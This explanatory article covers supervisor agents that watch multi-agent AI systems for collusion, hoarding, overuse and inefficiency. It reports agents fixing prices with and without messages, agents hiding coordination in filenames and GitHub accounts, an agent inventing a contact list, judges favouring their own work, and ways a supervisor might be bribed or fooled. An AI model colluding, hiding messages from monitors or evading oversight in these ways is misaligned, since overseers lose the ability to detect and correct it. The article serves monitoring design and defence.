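# Supervisor agents that monitor many AI agents for collusion, hoarding and inefficiency

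## What a supervisor agent does and what it looks for

A supervisor agent is an AI system that reads the records of other AI agents' interactions and reports, blocks or corrects harmful group behaviour, without doing those agents' task itself. It might look for sellers that jointly keep prices high, a buyer that hoards capacity others need, or two agents that unknowingly do the same job. The idea draws on market surveillance and cartel screening, in which authorities search bids and prices for statistical signs of a secret agreement. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) applies both practices to AI and describes "overseer agents" with no stake in the rewards that the other agents pursue. The list of harms comes largely from research on multi-agent risk, especially *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues,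 2025), which sorts group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

### Agents, orchestrators and monitors

In current usage, an AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a search or places an order, reads the result, and picks its next step with little human direction. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses roughly this definition in its engineering account *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) and calls several such agents working together a multi-agent system. Hammond and colleagues also include AI systems that compete with one another, and they call the person or organisation an agent acts for its principal. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, use a formal model in which each agent has its own objective and the system has a separate one, so the system can do badly even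 when every agent does well by its own objective.

Many multi-agent systems have an agent in charge, usually called an orchestrator or lead agent. In Anthropic's research product, the lead agent breaks a user's question into parts, starts a subagent for each, gives every subagent an objective and a boundary, and combines the results. An orchestrator is therefore part of the team, and people judge it by the finished answer. A supervisor hands out no work and delivers no answer. This difference matters because the orchestrator can itself cause the trouble. Early versions of Anthropic's system started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries, which is the kind of problem a supervisor should report.

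A supervisor agent reads many agents' records side by side, which lets it check for patterns that no single record shows. The more familiar single-agent monitor reads one agent's record at a time and checks whether that agent broke a rule, leaked a secret or attempted something dangerous. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a description of research the foundation wants to fund, treats collusion and cascading failures as group behavior and warns that oversight designed for individual agents may not carry over to them. Huang and colleagues conclude from simulations that agent-level safeguards alone cannot prevent such failures, though the safeguard they discuss most is a warning or norm in the agents' prompts.

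One of Huang and colleagues' scenarios shows how that can matter. Five agents, which produce images, text, video, code and speech, share a server with 20 units of compute per round. Each may request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests add up to 20 or less, every agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, the server slows everyone down by this rule:

amount received = amount requested × (20 ÷ total requested)²

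Suppose all five agents ask for 8 units. The total is 40, the ratio is one half, and its square is one quarter, so each agent receives 2 units and half the server sits idle. If each had asked for 4 units, each would have received 4.

Every request of 8 was within the limits, so a monitor that reads one agent at a time finds nothing wrong. An agent always gets the most compute by making the largest permitted request, whatever the others do. If one agent drops to 4 while the others stay at 8, it receives about 1.2 units and they each receive about 2.5. In the good outcome everyone asks for 4, but an agent that then raises its request to 8 gets about 5.6 and reduces the others to 2.8 each. The problem lies in the rule and in the sum of the requests, and only a monitor that reads all five agents can see that sum.

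### An invented marketplace

The behaviours are easier to tell apart in a single setting, such as an invented marketplace where 20 AI agents trade computing time. Five sellers post prices for the 1,000 compute hours available each day, and 15 buyers request hours. All figures about this marketplace are made up to illustrate a method and are not evidence about real agents.

### Collusion, hoarding, overuse and inefficiency

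Collusion is coordination among some agents, called a coalition, that benefits them or a goal they share but harms others or undermines the system's purpose. Hammond and colleagues note that there is no generally agreed definition, and that the everyday notion fits AI poorly because it involves intent and illegality. It is hard to say that a simple trading algorithm intends anything, and existing law may not cover what it does. The definition used here avoids both problems because it is based on coordination and the harm it does to others.

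In explicit collusion, the agents communicate, so a supervisor looks for messages followed by conduct that matches them. In tacit collusion, they exchange no messages but watch and respond to each other's moves, so the supervisor has to examine the moves themselves. It first compares them with a competitive baseline, the prices, bids or allocations expected if every agent acted independently. Huang and colleagues give two formal conditions. First, the group's average joint payoff over the long run exceeds the most it could earn under competition. Second, no agent would gain over time by breaking away, because the others would respond.

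Suppose an hour in the invented marketplace costs each seller $2 to provide, and all five sellers charge $3 for weeks although hours go unsold. One seller cuts its price to $2.50. The other four drop to $2.10 for three days, then all five return to $3. The high price alone would be weak evidence of collusion, since a shortage of hours could also explain it. The unsold hours make a shortage unlikely, and the response to the price cut fits the second condition. A statistical test for such patterns, called a screen, picks out cases for closer review but proves nothing by itself. Idowu and colleagues describe how electricity regulators screen bids and prices for values that bunch together and for capacity that several producers withhold at once.

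Huang and colleagues use "tacit" for collusion that nobody instructed, but the seller agents that kept prices high in some of their runs could send each other short messages. The more usual definition depends on communication, so a run in which the sellers used those messages to agree on prices would count as explicit collusion. Hammond and colleagues suspect that the distinction may be less clear for AI agents anyway, since their ways of communicating can differ greatly from human ones.

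Hoarding means holding more of a scarce resource than one uses or needs while others go without. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. A supervisor can look for a gap between what an agent holds and what it uses, at a time when other agents' requests go unmet. Both conditions are necessary, because a buyer in the invented marketplace that reserves 300 hours and runs jobs on 90 of them does little harm on a day when nobody else wants the remaining 210.

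Huang and colleagues define a related behavior, "priority monopolization", in which one or more agents take nearly all of a resource over some period and at least one outsider gets too little to finish its task. A test for this measures shares of the resource, so it catches a coalition that uses every hour it takes. A test for idle holdings would miss that coalition, which gives a supervisor reason to run both.

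Overuse occurs when many agents together demand more of a shared resource than it can bear, though no single agent holds most of it, as with the five agents on the shared server. The signs are individually modest requests that add up to more than capacity, along with slower service or a shrinking stock. If each of the 15 buyers in the invented marketplace requests 80 hours, the total is 1,200 against a supply of 1,000, yet each buyer accounts for only a fifteenth of that total. Huang and colleagues add the condition that some feasible allocation would have let the group do its job. Without one, the resource was too small, and correcting the agents' behaviour would not have been enough.

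Inefficiency is the gap between what a group of agents achieves and what it could achieve with the same resources. The most common visible sign is duplicated work. Anthropic reports that when its lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Other signs are tasks that no agent picked up and exchanges that repeat without progress. Inefficiency is the hardest of the four to measure because someone has to estimate what the group could have achieved.

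These four behaviours do not match Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes one for one. Duplicated work by agents with a common goal is miscoordination in their terms. Hoarding and overuse mostly belong under conflict. Their broad definition of conflict includes any outcome among agents with partly opposed interests that could be changed to make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

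### Innocent behaviour that looks the same

Each sign has innocent causes, and a supervisor that ignores them will punish agents for doing their jobs well.

Honest coordination is the behaviour most easily confused with collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) studies groups of language-model agents that discuss a question in public and reach one decision, while a hidden subset may be steering towards its own target. Its honest comparison groups include agents that coordinate privately for legitimate reasons, agents that are told to collude and refuse, agents that openly state a preference, and groups in which costs openly favour the option a coalition would have chosen. A monitor that has only learned to react to private messages, or to the topic of collusion, would flag some of these groups.

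Agents can also change their behaviour together without any contact. If electricity becomes more expensive one morning, all five sellers in the invented marketplace may raise their prices within the hour. Idowu and colleagues note that shared training data and similar designs can also make agents look coordinated, and they call the difficulty of separating beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion the "boundary problem". They suggest using a baseline specific to each domain, but concede that in a new application nobody may know what competitive behaviour looks like. I think this is the weakest part of the whole approach, because the definition of tacit collusion depends on a competitive baseline, which is often an assumption.

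A prudent reserve looks like hoarding until the agent uses it. In the invented marketplace, a buyer might hold 120 hours a day, use only 40 of them from Monday to Thursday, and run a 115-hour job on Friday. On Wednesday, its record is the same as that of a buyer that never needs more than 40. Past peaks in use, a declared deadline, or a habit of releasing hours once the need has passed would help a supervisor tell them apart. Even a well-intentioned reserve keeps resources from others. The restaurant assistant eventually cancels its spare bookings, but other diners cannot have the tables until it does.

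A useful double check can look like waste to a supervisor, because in both cases the record shows two agents working on the same problem. Anthropic's developer guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends having one agent produce a piece of work and a second verify it, for example by writing and running tests on the first agent's code. The guide considers the extra compute worthwhile when a wrong answer would be worse than spending compute on another attempt. It also warns that agents sharing a store of findings without a coordinator may independently pursue the same lead. The difference is in how the second result is used. A verifier's verdict can send the work back, whereas a second investigator's findings may add nothing. Anthropic also warns that a verifier without clear criteria will approve whatever it receives, so even a formal check can add nothing.

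### How to measure a monitor

Because the signs mislead, researchers test a monitor on cases whose answers they already know and count both the harmful cases it misses and the innocent ones it flags. Suppose a supervisor judges each of the 20 agents in the invented marketplace once a day for 50 days, which makes 1,000 verdicts. Two sellers collude on 10 of those days, so the agent is colluding in 20 of the 1,000 cases.

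| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colluding | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Innocent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. About three in four flags are therefore wrong, even though the monitor catches most collusion and rarely flags an innocent case, because only 20 of the 1,000 cases are real. If 200 were real, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, a precision of 80%.

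Most monitors produce a score, and their users choose the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. A lower threshold raises recall but also produces more false alarms. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, is the probability that the monitor scores a random real case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The example contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the real case has the higher score in 18,620 of them (ties count as half). AUROC doesn't reflect how rare real cases are, so a monitor with an excellent AUROC can still have poor precision.

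All four measures also depend on what counts as a real case. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* distinguishes counting every attempt at collusion from counting only successful attempts, in which every colluder voted for the coalition's target. If 5 of the 20 real cases above were failed attempts, and the 4 cases the monitor missed were all among those 5, its recall would be 80% by the first count and 100% by the second.

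## Where the supervisor sits, what it records and how it stays independent

A supervisor agent can be built to read the other agents' records after they have finished, read the records as they arrive, or approve each action before an agent can take it. The earlier it checks, the more harm it can prevent, but the longer the agents have to wait.

### Reading afterwards, watching live or approving each action

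Reviewing the agents' activity afterwards doesn't slow them down, and it lets the supervisor work slowly. Idowu and colleagues call this auditing. An auditor can rebuild a whole interaction history, replay an episode with one condition changed, or check whether agents still coordinate when their messages are disrupted. Idowu and colleagues recommend running some audits after an alarm and others at random, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. However, an audit can't stop anything that happened before it.

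A supervisor that watches live can react while the agents are still working. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such supervisor. Software hooks copy each event into a queue, and the agents carry on without waiting for the supervisor to read it. This keeps delays small, but an action has usually already happened by the time it sets off an alarm.

Only a supervisor that approves actions in advance can stop the first harmful one, but it also delays harmless ones. If the agents in the invented marketplace place 600 orders a day and each check takes three seconds, the checks add a total of 30 minutes of waiting a day. A 5% false-alarm rate would also block about 30 harmless orders. The builder must also decide whether orders stop or go through unchecked when the supervisor breaks down. SupervisorAgent, which a later section describes, corrects wasted work and limits this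 overhead by stepping in only at selected moments.

Where the supervisor should sit depends largely on how long the evidence takes to build up. Suppose the five invented sellers overcharge by $0.80 an hour on 800 hours a day, which costs buyers $640 daily. If a price test needs 14 days of data, buyers lose $8,960 before any supervisor can conclude much, and checking the data nightly instead of live adds at most another $640. Live monitoring matters more for hoarding. If a buyer reserves 300 hours at nine in the morning and leaves most of them idle, a nightly audit finds the problem after the hours have expired. A sensible marketplace would therefore enforce simple limits when orders are placed, monitor holdings live, and test prices afterwards.

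### What goes into a record

A supervisor can find only what has been logged. Idowu and colleagues propose logging messages with their times and routes, actions such as bids and prices, and every read or write of shared memory. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, adds that each running copy of an agent needs its own identifier, because several copies of one model can otherwise look like a single agent. Each identifier should also lead to a named owner. The report distinguishes between which agent caused an outcome and who authorised that agent. Sometimes no one agent is clearly the cause, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions and is attributable to the whole group.

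A supervisor that records only chat messages can miss coordination between agents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made a hidden message board out of filenames in an internal package manager, which a log of messages would have missed. In a separate case, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories. They used GitHub accounts that other agents had created, so a log of account names would have pointed to the wrong agents.

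The following record describes one order in the invented marketplace.

| Field | Invented entry | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Wednesday, 09:14:07 | Tacit collusion, from the order in which agents move |
| Agent | Buyer 7, running copy 3 | All four behaviours, since every test needs to know who acted |
| Owner | Company K, which also owns buyer 11 | Collusion or hoarding spread over one owner's agents |
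| Underlying model | Model A | Innocent similarity between agents built on one model |
| Message | To buyer 11: "I have the morning jobs, take the afternoon ones" | Explicit collusion, or an honest division of work |
| Prices on view | All five sellers at $3.00 | Tacit collusion, from what an agent could respond to |
| Action | Orders 120 hours from seller 2 at $3.00 | Collusion on prices |
| Tool call | Demand forecast: 40 hours today, 115 on Friday | Hoarding, or a prudent reserve |
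| Memory write | Shared note 12: "Keep 120 hours a day until Friday's job" | Coordination outside the message channel |
| Hours requested, held and used | 120, 120 and 40 | Overuse, from the sum of requests; hoarding, from hours held but not used |
| Requests left unmet | 60 hours, from three other buyers | Hoarding, since others must be going without |
| Outcome | Two jobs finished, one of which buyer 11 had already done | Inefficiency |

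The marketplace can fill in the hours used, the unmet requests and the outcome only at the end of the day, so a supervisor that approves orders in advance has to decide without them. This is another reason to keep its rules simple. The forecast and the note suggest that buyer 7 is keeping a reserve for Friday, but buyer 7 supplied both, so the supervisor should check whether the Friday job runs.

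Supervisors need to log memory writes carefully. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude model, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name, and agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, and each spent more than eight hours on it. A log of who created the file, and from what source, would have let a supervisor see that the file didn't come from a real list.

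The marketplace should write these records itself, because agents could tamper with any log they can edit. He and colleagues assume that the supervisor and its underlying infrastructure remain secure. That is a large assumption after the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents' message board was inside a system they had compromised. Some fields will be missing when agents belong to different companies, which a later section discusses. If the supervisor's operator also runs the models, it could also record their internal activations.

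### The interaction graph

An interaction graph arranges the records by who dealt with whom. Each agent is a node, and each message or trade is an edge, an arrow from one node to another with a time and some content attached. The graphs of He and colleagues also include nodes for the tools that agents use and, in one of their test systems, for a memory store that all the agents share.

Suppose seller 1 in the invented marketplace writes "maintenance until noon, 3.00" in a shared note, and sellers 2 and 4 read it and raise their prices to $3.00 within ten minutes. Each transcript shows a seller using a note or changing a price, neither of which is suspicious alone. The graph shows a path from seller 1 through the note to sellers 2 and 4, followed by the same price rise from both. The graph can also expose waste. If buyer 2 passes a job to buyer 6, which passes it to buyer 9, which sends it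 back to buyer 2, each handoff may look reasonable, but the graph shows a loop that produces no finished work.

Splitting up a harmful task creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anderson describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that divided a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces and had separate Claude subagents carry them out. A supervisor could at least read the pieces together if it had edges leading back to the agent that handed out the work.

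Before the agents start, SentinelAgent builds its graph by mapping every route that their configuration permits, and while they run it adds the interactions that occur. It then checks whether each agent keeps to its role, whether each message contains something dangerous, such as a planted instruction, and whether a sequence of steps matches a library of risky paths. A language model drafts that library and security experts revise it. When a path matches, SentinelAgent rechecks the agents and messages involved with a stricter threshold, and if it still finds nothing wrong, a person decides.

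The shape of the graph is often not enough to detect misconduct. In He and colleagues' test on an email assistant, the attacks followed the same routes as ordinary automatic replies, so the supervisor also had to examine the content of the messages and the tool calls. Tacit collusion is harder to detect, because sellers that only watch each other's posted prices exchange no messages. If the supervisor drew an edge whenever one seller saw another's price, the graph would have the same 20 edges, linking all five invented sellers in both directions, on days with and without collusion. The supervisor therefore has to test the prices themselves.

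He and colleagues list collusion among the problems SentinelAgent can detect, but their two case studies, on the email assistant and on Microsoft's general-purpose Magentic-One system, test malicious instructions rather than collusion between agents. They also give no detection rate or false-alarm rate. SentinelAgent is a useful design for collecting and arranging evidence, but how well it would catch colluding agents remains unknown.

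### Errors that the supervisor shares with the agents

A supervisor with complete records may still misread them in the same way as the agents it watches. If buyer 7 mistakes two descriptions of one job for two jobs, a supervisor built on the same model may make the same mistake and miss the duplicated work.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, against the 33% that random choice would give. Models from the same developer agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers differed. A model used to mark the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, because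 it marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked panels of language models which of two responses was better, and compared their choices with reference answers. They convert a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

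equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

The main panel had ten judges, made from five openly available models, each given two different prompts. The average correlation between judges was 0.206, which gives 10 ÷ 2.85, or about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had a correlation of 0.56 on one set of questions and was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as within one company (0.40).

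Mixing leading models with weaker open ones gave more independent evidence, since the correlation between the two groups was only 0.07, but it did not always give better verdicts. On one dataset, the three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven. On another, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Using a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and models built specifically for scoring make correlated errors.

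Judges can also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. This held even for a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so taking model names out of the records is a weak safeguard. The size and even the direction of the effect vary between models. *UDA* (2025) reports values from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, where a negative value means a model underrates itself.

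A related bias depends on where the judged action appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate an action either in a new conversation or as a follow-up to a conversation in which they appeared to have taken it. In one test, the AUROC for telling working code from faulty code was 0.99 in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated code from its previous turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one turn. In another test, a model became five times as likely to approve code that had followed a planted malicious instruction. Simply telling the model it had written the code did not produce the bias.

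A supervisor that reads other agents' records in a new conversation should avoid most of this last effect. The effect could return when the supervisor corrects an agent and later judges, in the same conversation, whether the correction worked. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was weaker or absent when models rated material that others had written, so testing a self-monitoring system on a fixed set of old records can make it look better than it is.

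Anderson recommends that monitors be different models from the agents, ideally from a different family, because misbehaviour that develops in one copy of a model may also develop in others. This is sound advice, but the results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that switching to another supplier's model adds little independence of judgment. Their tests involved choosing between pairs of responses, and nobody has shown that the same figures hold for reading marketplace records. A builder would do better to measure the overlap directly, by giving the supervisor and the agents the same known cases and counting the errors they share. Some checks need no language model at all. A program that adds up requested hours will not share a model's misreading, though its total will be wrong if the hours were entered incorrectly.

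### Buying the supervisor's silence

A supervisor with perfect judgment might still report falsely if it gained more by doing so. Economists have studied this problem since 1986, when Jean Tirole modelled a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who tells the principal how the agent behaved. The agent can offer the supervisor a share of its gains in return for a favourable report. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) summarises Tirole's main findings, which are that information from a corruptible supervisor can still be useful and that the best contract prevents bribery.

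Honest reporting survives when

reward for a true alarm − reward for a clean report ≥ what the agents lose if the alarm goes out

The right-hand side is the most that the agents would pay for the supervisor's silence. Suppose two sellers in the invented marketplace would together lose $600 from an alarm, and the supervisor earns nothing for a clean report. If a true alarm earns the supervisor $500, the sellers can offer it $550 to stay silent, which leaves the supervisor $50 better off and the sellers $50 better off between them. If the reward is $600, no offer can benefit both sides. If five sellers had $300 each at stake, the necessary reward would rise to $1,500, because a larger coalition can offer a larger bribe.

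Che and colleagues add a second agent and a supervisor that makes mistakes. The principal wants both agents to work but sees only whether the project succeeds. The project always succeeds if both work, and may still succeed if one shirks. The supervisor sees the truth with probability λ, and otherwise receives one of the four possible findings at random. Under the contract that rules out bribes, nobody is paid if the project fails. If it succeeds, the 
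payments for a wage of $100 are as follows.

| Report | Agent A | Agent B | Supervisor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both worked | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Only A worked | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Only B worked | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Neither worked | $0 | $0 | $200 |

Every row adds up to $200, so no group gains by changing the report. The cost of effort determines the wage. Suppose working costs an agent $70, the project succeeds half the time when one agent shirks, and λ is 0.6. An agent that works receives its wage with probability 0.8, of which 0.6 comes from accurate supervision and 0.2 from lucky guesses. An agent that shirks receives it with probability 0.1, because the project must succeed and the supervisor must guess in its favour. Working therefore raises the chance of payment by 0.7, so a $100 wage adds $70 in expected pay, just enough to cover the cost of effort.

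When the supervisor errs often, this contract punishes many agents that worked. Che and colleagues find that the principal can then do better by tolerating some bribes. Their alternative contract pays the supervisor nothing, and pays both agents in full if the report says that neither worked. The principal treats that report as a mistake because each agent does best by working if the other works. If the report would fault only one agent, that agent and the supervisor change it and split the wage, so an agent that was wrongly faulted recovers part of its pay.

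The following totals apply their formulas to the same example, with agents that are neutral about risk and bribes that split the wage equally.

| Principal's total cost | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No supervisor | $280 | $280 | $280 |
| Some bribes tolerated | $299 | $264 | $224 |
| Bribes ruled out | $431 | $295 | $200 |

In this example, a supervisor is worth using only if λ exceeds 0.2. Tolerating bribes is cheapest when λ is between 0.2 and about 0.43, and ruling them out is cheapest above that.

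That result depends on the two workers acting separately, which is why a report that neither worked must be wrong. Che and colleagues note that if the workers coordinate and act as one, the principal should again prevent collusion with the supervisor. A supervisor agent that looks for coalitions has to allow for that case, so the result should not reassure anyone who runs one.

### What counts as a reward for an AI supervisor

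The nearest equivalent to a wage for a language model is the score that shapes its behaviour during training, since paying it more for each alarm has no obvious meaning once it is in use. If that score rises with the marketplace's sales, the supervisor has a stake in the agents' success before any of them offers it anything. Idowu and colleagues require that a supervisor have no such stake, so this would break their condition. They also want the team that improves the agents' performance to have no control over the detection thresholds.

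Training that rewarded an AI supervisor for every alarm would encourage false ones, because the supervisor can write any report. In the model of Che and colleagues, a large reward for alarms does not lead to false accusations because the supervisor cannot invent a bad report without an agent's help. An AI supervisor's reward should therefore depend on whether the alarm was right, which requires cases with known answers. Tirole argued that a corruptible supervisor becomes less useful as its information becomes harder to check. This suggests that alarms should cite particular records, which are easier to check than a suspicion score.

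Reducing what agents can offer is a cheaper way for builders to satisfy the inequality than raising the reward. A supervisor that holds no account in the marketplace, takes no requests from the agents and never trades with them has little to gain from a deal. Agents may still influence it through the text they write in the records it reads, because a language model may respond to that text without receiving anything in return.

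Khullar and colleagues found leniency even where nobody had offered a bribe, and no payment rule would remove it. Anderson warns that if bad behaviour still earns agents a high reward during training, adding a language model to grade it pushes them to hide that behaviour or collude with the grader. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating supervisors so that agents cannot adapt to one set of blind spots. But on Hossain and colleagues' test, three leading models were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges, so switching between them may leave many of those blind spots in place.

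## Testing prices and bids for collusion

When agents collude tacitly, a supervisor can test only their prices and bids, and it usually starts with a collusion index. The index places the observed price on a scale from full competition to a perfect cartel, in which sellers price as if they were one firm. It measures only how high prices are, so the supervisor needs other tests to find out whether the sellers are keeping them high together.

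### The collusion index

The supervisor first estimates the competitive price, which serves as the baseline. Next it estimates the joint-profit price, which a single owner of all the sellers would choose. The index is the position of the observed price between the two:

collusion index = (observed price − competitive price) ÷ (joint-profit price − competitive price)

Suppose the invented marketplace opens a separate market for faster computing hours, which cost each of its five sellers $12 to provide. Buyers want 50 × (28 − price) of these hours a day. The competitive price is $12, because competition pushes the price down to cost. A single owner would charge $20, selling 400 hours at a margin of $8 and earning $3,200 a day, more than at any other price. If the sellers actually charge $18, the index is (18 − 12) ÷ (20 − 12) = 0.75.

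Researchers often use profits instead of prices in the same formula. At $18, sellers sell 500 hours at a margin of $6 and earn $3,000, which gives a profit index of 3,000 ÷ 3,200, or 0.94. The two indexes differ widely when prices rise above the monopoly price. At $26, sellers sell only 100 hours and earn $1,400, so the profit index drops to 0.44 while the price index rises to 1.75. A supervisor that looked only at profits would conclude that the market had become more competitive, although buyers were paying $8 more per hour.

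*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found markets like this among real language models. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds and could not communicate. They ran on the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee tested 11 combinations of models 20 times each. An item cost 1.00 to supply, the competitive price was 1.33 and the joint-profit price was 2.05. The averages below cover the last 50 rounds when all four sellers used the same model.

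| Model | Price | Price index | Profit index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

The GPT sellers usually drifted to prices so high that buyers left, and in 14 of the 20 runs the average price ended well above the joint-profit level. Yet the profit index makes these sellers look more than competitive. Averages also hide large differences between markets. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price, and the other half ended between about 1.6 and 2.2. A supervisor should compute both indices and look at each market separately.

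### What happens when the baseline is wrong

Lee could calculate the competitive price because he had chosen the demand formula. He computed each simulated seller's best price given the others' prices, and repeated this until the prices stopped changing. A supervisor of a live market has to estimate demand and costs, or take a baseline from a period or a similar market that it believes was competitive. Different estimates give different indices for the same $18 price in the invented marketplace.

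| Estimated competitive price | Estimated joint-profit price | Index at $18 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 | $20 | 0.80 |
| $12 | $20 | 0.75 |
| $16 | $20 | 0.50 |
| $18 | $20 | 0.00 |
| $12 | $24 | 0.50 |
| $12 | $18 | 1.00 |

A $2 error in the competitive price has little effect here because the observed price is near the top of the scale. Larger errors can make a cartel look like a competitive market. An error in the cost is worse than the table suggests because it moves both ends of the scale. If a fast hour really costs $16 to provide, the joint-profit price is $22 and the index is only 0.33.

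Even in a laboratory, the competitive baseline can be partly a matter of choice. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran a market with five sellers, who valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers, who valued it at $100. Each agent could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds. The researchers used the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. But any price from $80 to $100 would let everyone trade, because there were as many buyers as sellers, so $90 is more a convention than a prediction of the price under competition.

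In ten sessions where GPT-4.1 sellers could message each other, the average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 in ten sessions without messages. If the joint-profit price is $100, the most a buyer would pay, the index with messages is 0.05. It rises to 0.23 if the baseline is the $87.71 average from the sessions without messages. Both figures are uncertain because the 95% intervals for the two average prices overlap. Despite the higher average price, sellers with messages earned less in total than sellers without them, $451 compared with $613, though these intervals also overlap.

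Pressure from the chief executive had a much clearer effect on prices than the sellers' messages did. When the executive threatened in a note to decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy margins, the average trade price rose to $96.26, an index of 0.63 on the $90 baseline. Agrawal and colleagues also tested an overseer agent that scored the sellers' messages for collusion and could restrict them to five characters. Prices under the overseer averaged $86.24 without the note and $96.16 with it, almost the same as with the note and no overseer. A supervisor that polices messages may achieve little if the agents' instructions push them towards high prices.

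A baseline from one set-up may also fail in another. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that prices in markets made up only of language-model sellers ranged from near the level that maximises joint profit to the competitive level, depending on how the agents were deployed. Agents that received summarised price histories and could see rivals' prices were among those that ended at the competitive level. A supervisor that uses simulations as its baseline should therefore give the simulated agents the same model, memory and information as the real ones.

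### Screens for matched and unusually stable prices

Price screens look for patterns in the prices themselves, so they don't need estimates of cost or demand. Competition authorities have used them mainly on bids for public contracts. Competition Policy International (2023) notes that most of the 16 authorities that contributed papers to a 2022 OECD meeting used or planned to use screens, almost all for procurement. Authorities have less experience with posted prices like those in the invented marketplace.

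A simple screen compares the current spread of sellers' prices with the past spread. Suppose the five invented sellers once charged $11.40, $11.80, $12.00, $12.30 and $12.50. The standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, was $0.38, or 3.2% of the average price. Now four charge $18.00 and the fifth charges $18.05, so the standard deviation is 0.1% of the average. The supervisor repeats the calculation for every day, finds the date the spread collapsed, and checks whether costs, demand or the marketplace's rules changed at the same time. A second version follows one seller over time and flags a price that stays fixed while the seller's costs change.

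Idowu and colleagues describe screens for subtler patterns. Some use the distribution of bids or the rotation of winners, and others examine subgroups of bidders because a coalition may include only some of them. Subgroup screens matter in a marketplace with many honest sellers, whose varied prices could hide three colluding sellers with similar prices.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game that this kind of screen would flag. Three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

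The messages are strong evidence of collusion in the version where agents could message each other, but matching prices alone are much weaker evidence. Sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under full competition, though those prices would be close to wholesale. Anthropic calls the matching without messages collusion, but it doesn't publish the prices from those runs, a benchmark to compare them with, or the number of runs. It also doesn't report whether the agents punished a seller that charged less. The account shows that agents can match prices without talking, but not how much buyers lost or what kept the prices in place.

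Lee's results suggest that price stability is a poor indicator of high prices. In runs that settled, all four sellers typically charged the same price to the cent. Of the 20 all-DeepSeek runs, 14 settled and ten ended near the competitive price, so a screen for stable prices would have flagged at least four runs with near-competitive prices. It would not have flagged any of the 20 GPT runs, where prices never settled but averaged more than a cartel would charge.

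### When copies of one model act alike

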